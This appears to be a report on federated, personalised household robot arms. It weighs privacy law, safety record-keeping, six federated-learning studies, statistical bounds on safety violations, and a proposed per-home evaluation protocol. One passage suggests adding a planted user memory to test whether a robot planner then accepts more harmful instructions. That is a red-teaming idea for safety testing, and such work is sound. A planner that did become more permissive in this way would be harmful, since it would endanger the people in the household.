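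Privacy law varies by state, with about 20 frameworks according to the Mondaq article. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric identifiers such as face geometry, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. If 50 of the arms were in Illinois and each scanned the faces of four guests without consent, the maker could owe $200,000 to $1 million, counting one violation per guest. An arm that detected people without measuring their faces would avoid most of this liability. Federal rules on children's online privacy require verifiable parental consent for data from children under 13. The toddler's parents could consent when they set up the arm, but the wheelchair user could not consent for her nephew.

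American regulators have also ordered companies to delete models. In a 2023 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission required Ring, which makes home security cameras, to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. That remedy does not cover a customer who lawfully shared her data and later changes her mind.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, requires separate consent for sensitive information, which includes health data and all data about children under 14. If deletion is technically hard to achieve, the company must stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures. This fallback is hard to apply to a shared model, because running the model on 1,000 robot arms goes beyond storage.

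### Companies that collect the footage

Some home-robot companies collect recordings centrally. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, launched a cleaning service in July 2026 using humanoid robots that a remote operator and AI control together. Customers cannot refuse the cameras, and the company's website says the video, including unblurred faces, "is the training data", according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. The company keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. It says it will not use deleted footage again but cannot "un-train" a model that has already learned from it. The Gadgeteer (2026) reports that the terms also give Tau a perpetual licence to the footage, even after the customer closes the account.

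Tau does limit its collection in other ways. The robots' microphones are off, they enter bedrooms and bathrooms only if the customer opts in, and the company promises not to run facial recognition. It is also unusually open about the fact that the price of the service is tied to the recordings.

These terms would face legal problems in the EU, where consent must be as easy to withdraw as to give and a licence cannot override the right to erasure. California also gives consumers a right to deletion, but its main privacy law covers only businesses above certain thresholds, and a company with eight robots may fall below them.

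The maker of the 1,000 arms would be in a better position than Tau on recordings, since it never receives them, but it would find it harder to remove one customer's influence from its model. Tau has all its footage in one place and could, at some expense, retrain without that customer's visits. The federated maker would have to ask the other 999 households to take part again.

### Records that safety needs and privacy discourages

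The GDPR's data minimisation principle allows a company to process only the personal data that its purpose requires, but safety law requires companies to keep some records. For self-evolving machines, the Machinery Regulation requires makers to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year, and to keep a log of safety software versions for five years. Both records may be used only to show an authority that the machine complies, so the maker could not also use them for training. If the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the provider must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

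The arm could meet these duties without storing video. It could record ten numbers ten times a second during each attempt, such as its distance to the nearest person, its speed, its grip force and whether the filter intervened. With 20 attempts a day of 30 seconds each, a year's log would take up less than 100 MB and fit easily on the arm. The log would still show when the user gets up, how often she needs help and how long her grip takes to close, so an inspector should get only the entries relevant to the question, and the arm should delete the rest on schedule.

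A numerical log may not be enough to explain an accident. If the arm hits a carer because the camera mistook her for a chair, the log will not record a person there. The maker could store a short video clip whenever the force sensors register an unexpected contact. This would add little video, but nearly all of it would show people being hurt or frightened.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and considers a product's ability to keep learning when judging whether it is defective. A court may presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. A maker that protected its customers' privacy by keeping almost no data would have little evidence to rebut the presumption.

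The injured carer needs the clip, but the user may want it deleted because it shows her in her nightdress. The GDPR allows a company to refuse erasure when it needs data for legal claims, so the maker could keep the clip. But if the only copy is on the arm, the user can delete it before anyone makes another. The maker could protect both women by storing an encrypted copy with an independent party, if it can find one, so that neither the maker nor the user could open it alone.

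## Has any system been shown to be personalised, private and safe at once?

No study or commercial fleet described here has shown personalisation, privacy and safety together. The six main federated systems for embodied agents each cover one or two of these demands, and none of their papers reports how often the robots broke a safety limit. FedMVLA (Liu and colleagues) has the best privacy evidence because it is the only one with a formal privacy guarantee. RoboFL (Zhang and colleagues) and FedVLA (Miao and colleagues) have the best physical evidence because both teams ran their systems on real robot arms and counted successes.

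### What the six studies measured

| Study | Gain for each user | Formal privacy guarantee | Safety violations | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Wang, FedVLN (2022) | Only an average over buildings | None, only a score from 0 to 3 | Not reported | None |
| Miao and colleagues, FedVLA (2025) | Success for each client, but each client is a task | None | Not reported | UR3 arm, four tasks |
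| Yang and colleagues, pFedNavi (2026) | Only an average over buildings | None | Not reported | None |
| *ForgeVLA* (2026) | None, since all clients share one policy | No ε with its results | Not reported | SO-ARM101 arm, no success rates |
| Zhang and colleagues, RoboFL (2026) | Not reported, and clients are institutions | None, as the paper states | Not reported | Franka arm, six tasks |
| Liu and colleagues, FedMVLA (2026) | Not reported | Yes, for one trajectory | Not reported, with safety checks left to future work | None |

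The averages in the first column can hide homes that did worse. Zhou and Wang tested adaptation in 11 buildings that were new to their agents, and the best version gained an average of 0.9 percentage points over training alone. That could mean a small gain in every building, or large gains in some and losses in others. Yang and colleagues showed that results varied widely between buildings under plain averaging, and used this to argue for personalisation. But they reported their own method's results as an average over buildings, which doesn't show whether the worst buildings improved.

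Miao and colleagues do give a figure for each client, and on the real robot arm all four clients did at least as well with their method as with plain averaging. However, the clients differ in the task they perform, such as opening a drawer, not in the person they serve. They also didn't test a client that trained alone, so the results don't show what a client gains by joining the federation.

These experiments did not put anyone's privacy at risk either. FedMVLA's simulated clients differ in their objects, scene textures and robot bodies. Zhang and colleagues state that their real-robot tests collected no personally identifiable information, which is good research practice but means the tests did not assess household privacy. They also acknowledge that updates may still leak information to an attacker.

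Zhou and Wang's privacy score is 0 for sharing data, 1 for sharing the whole model, 2 for sharing the language encoder and 3 for sharing nothing. It ranks methods by how much they send, not by what an attacker could learn. Zhou and Wang say they did not consider attacks that recover data from updates. Since Bhujel and colleagues' attack worked almost as well on part of a model as on all of it, a method that scores 2 might leak almost as much as one that scores 1. *ForgeVLA* claims "standard FL privacy guarantees" against a server that follows the protocol, and describes differential privacy as a possible addition.

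FedMVLA has a formal guarantee, but its tests examined the demands separately. Liu and colleagues turned privacy noise off when they compared FedMVLA with other systems, scaled it to 128 clients and jammed its radio link, then studied the noise separately. The privacy results are still encouraging, because FedMVLA's success rate at ε = 0.5 was ten points above the 62.6% that plain averaging achieved without noise. But the study doesn't show how FedMVLA performs when a large fleet, household-level noise and adaptation to individual users are combined.

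Other studies each fill only one gap. Tun and colleagues counted collisions, Duan and colleagues used real robot arms, and Ebrahimi and colleagues gave each client its own limits. Tau Robotics operates in real homes, but not with federated learning. A manufacturer may have tested a system for personalisation, privacy and safety without publishing the results.

### Why task success does not measure safety

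One of FedVLA's real-arm tasks was to sort pill bottles into trays by colour, and the arm succeeded in 73.3% of attempts. A failed attempt could leave the bottle on the table, which is harmless, or put it in the wrong tray, which could lead someone to take the wrong medicine. Miao and colleagues recorded each attempt only as a success or a failure, so their results don't distinguish between the two. Their simulator also detected collisions, but the paper reports only success.

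The same problem applies to RoboFL, whose real arm succeeded at pouring water in 34 of 60 attempts. In the other 26, the arm may have stopped before it reached the cup or poured the water onto the table, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

Successful attempts can be unsafe too. An arm that brings the wheelchair user her cup after brushing her nephew's face has completed the task. Suppose one policy completes 90 deliveries out of 100 and touches someone's face in five, while another completes 70 and touches nobody. Most people would want the second in their home, despite its lower success rate.

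Safety violations cannot occur in the navigation studies. Agents in Room-to-Room move between fixed points in a scanned building, so they cannot collide with furniture, and no people walk through the rooms.

*ForgeVLA* also reports Pass@50, the probability that a task succeeds at least once in 50 attempts. It was 100% on all four benchmarks, including the one where only 55.2% of individual attempts succeeded. A policy that succeeds in 6% of attempts would have a 95% chance of passing. Pass@50 is a reasonable test of whether a policy can do a task at all, but a household needs to know the chance that something goes wrong at least once. If an arm hurts someone in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one injury in 50 attempts is 39%.

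### How many clean attempts are enough

Even a study that counted violations and found none would leave a lot of room for danger. If the true violation rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ clean attempts in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

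Liu and colleagues ran 50 test attempts for each of their 16 clients, or 800 per training run. The table applies the formula to numbers like these, as if no attempt had involved a safety failure.

| Clean attempts | Comparable test | Highest plausible rate | Violations a day at 100 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One FedMVLA client | 5.8% | 5.8 |
| 360 | All of RoboFL's trials on the real arm | 0.83% | 0.83 |
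| 800 | All 16 FedMVLA clients | 0.37% | 0.37 |
| 30,000 | None of the six studies | 0.01% | 0.01 |

A system with no violations in 800 attempts could still have a true violation rate high enough to cause roughly one every three days in a busy home. Each arm in the running example makes only 20 attempts a day, so the same rate would mean one violation every 13 days in each home, but about 75 a day across the fleet of 1,000.

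Pooling the clients also assumes that they are alike. Suppose one of the 16 clients had a violation rate of 5% and the others had none. The average rate would be 0.31%, which is below the 0.37% bound that 800 clean attempts can establish. There would also be an 8% chance that all 50 attempts in the dangerous home were clean, in which case the test would miss the problem. The 0.37% bound therefore applies to the average client, while the bound for each individual client is 5.8%.

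The calculation also requires test attempts that resemble real use. Thirty thousand deliveries in an empty kitchen would say very little about a toddler.

### The measures that Borazjani and colleagues propose

The EMBODY paper by Borazjani and colleagues proposes four relevant measures, without applying them to a system.

**Gain per agent** is how much better each robot performs after adaptation than with the shared model. Most of the table lacks this figure, and measuring it takes more testing than one might expect. FedVLA beat plain averaging by about 7 percentage points on three of its four real-arm tasks, or one extra success in 15 attempts. A study would need roughly 630 attempts with each model to reliably detect a true gain of that size.

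**Misalignment after adaptation** still needs a test. A maker could check for it by having every robot run the signed test scenes before and after it adapts.

An arm that works mostly in an empty room will have few collisions however badly it behaves near people, so its rate of safety violations over all attempts can be misleading. It would be fairer to count violations per attempt with a person within reach, and to record the severity of each.

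Of the four quantities, task performance under privacy noise is the only one that any of the six studies has measured in full. None of them reports the matching figure for safety.

Borazjani and colleagues also warn that a centrally trained foundation model may develop unsafe behaviour unless someone verifies it centrally. For the federated version, they rely on auditing modules on the device and on undoing bad adaptations. If the local part never leaves the home, this auditing has to produce the evidence that central checks would otherwise provide, and none of the six studies tested this auditing.

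### What existing safety benchmarks can test

Several tests do measure unsafe behaviour in embodied agents, but their authors ran them on policies that had not adapted to a particular household.

| Test | What it counts | Result | What a retest after adaptation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HazardArena* | Hazardous tasks completed, beside harmless twins | 39.6% on a real arm, 0.4% after refusal training | The adapted policy, on an arm it can control |
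| Hu and colleagues | Collisions with still obstacles, in simulation | 31.1% with a safety filter | The local part, loaded into the simulator |
| Agarwal | Collisions with still and moving obstacles, in simulation | 27.3% with a safety filter | The local part, loaded into the simulator |
| Nakao and Takemoto | Responses to harmful instructions that break medical ethics | 54.4% on average across 72 language models | The user's prompts, memories and learned skills |

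In principle, a researcher could run any of these before and after personalisation and compare the results. The last is probably the easiest to adapt, because a home robot's planner may store user preferences as text. The researcher could add a memory such as "she dislikes being asked to confirm" and check whether the planner then accepts more harmful instructions.

The physical tests are harder to repeat. An arm adapted to one kitchen, camera position and set of calibration errors may fail in the benchmark's kitchen. It would then complete fewer hazardous tasks and look safer.

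*HazardArena* pairs hazardous tasks with harmless twins, so comparing completion rates on the two can help distinguish caution from clumsiness. Before refusal training, the real arm completed 0.86 hazardous tasks for every harmless one. If adaptation or privacy noise halved both rates, the hazardous rate would fall from 39.6% to 19.8%, but the ratio would still be 0.86 because the arm would be less capable and no more cautious. The ratio doesn't capture accidents caused by clumsiness, such as a dropped pan, which need a separate count.

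Benchmarks also use the same definition of a violation for everyone. An arm coming within 30 cm of someone's lap might be a violation in the toddler's home but a normal handover for the wheelchair user, as long as both arms keep the manufacturer's minimum distance from people's heads. A retest therefore has to apply each home's own limits as well as that shared minimum.

None of these tests includes weeks of adaptation in which a user corrects and rewards the robot. The closest is an experiment by Coursey and colleagues, which measured violations before and after a simulated arm changed tasks, but it had no federation, privacy guarantee or user preferences.

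Small samples also limit the safety results. With Agarwal's filter, the real arm collided in 3 of 16 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 46% for the collision rate. The retrained π0 had no failures in 100 tests of dangerous handovers to the mannequin baby, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### A test that would settle it

A convincing test would measure violations in each home before and after adaptation, under a stated privacy guarantee for the whole household, and report the worst home. For the 1,000 arms, it could work like this:

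1. The maker fixes ε and δ for everything a household contributes over the whole programme. It also publishes what counts as a violation, such as a contact above the force limit, a gripper within 0.5 m of a head, or a glass released before the user has gripped it.
2. All 1,000 arms train the shared model under that guarantee. Twenty households agree to detailed measurement, and the maker recruits them to include a wheelchair user, a toddler and frequent visitors.
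3. In each of the 20 homes, the arm runs a fixed set of staged attempts with the shared model, with mannequins in place of people and the safety filter on. Force plates and separate cameras count the violations, so a fault in the arm's own camera can't hide them.
4. The arm adapts to its household for several weeks.
5. The arm repeats the same staged attempts with its adapted policy.
6. Independent researchers try to reconstruct household data from the updates, in case the maker has implemented the privacy protection incorrectly.

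The 20 homes have to train as part of the larger fleet, because noise strong enough to hide one household among 20 would leave almost nothing to learn from. Even with 1,000 arms, training might work only with a weak privacy guarantee of around ε = 8. The study should report that figure next to the violation rates. A parallel run in simulation without privacy noise would show how many of the violations the noise caused.

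The number of attempts needed depends on the smallest change the researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, each home needs about 1,800 staged attempts before adaptation and 1,800 after. At two minutes each, that is 120 hours of robot time per home. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about ten times as long, or 50 days of continuous running. For rare and serious accidents, the researchers would have to measure warning signs that occur more often, such as the closest approach to the mannequin's head or how often the filter activates.

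The worst home's violation rate can be high by chance alone. If all 20 homes had a true rate of 1%, each would have about 18 violations in 1,800 attempts, but the highest count would probably be about 26, or 1.4%. The researchers should rerun the worst few homes with fresh attempts before concluding that adaptation went wrong there.

The worst home's result also reveals something about that household. Adding enough noise to hide the household would make the result useless, so the test needs volunteers who have agreed to let the result be published. A maker can't collect the same figure from its ordinary customers and still claim household-level privacy for them.

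Suppose every home starts with a violation rate of 1%. After adaptation, 19 homes improve to 0.6% and the toddler's home rises to 4%. The average falls from 1% to 0.77%, and task success probably rises in all 20 homes. By the measures the six studies report, personalisation would have worked, but each attempt in the toddler's home would be four times as likely to involve a violation.
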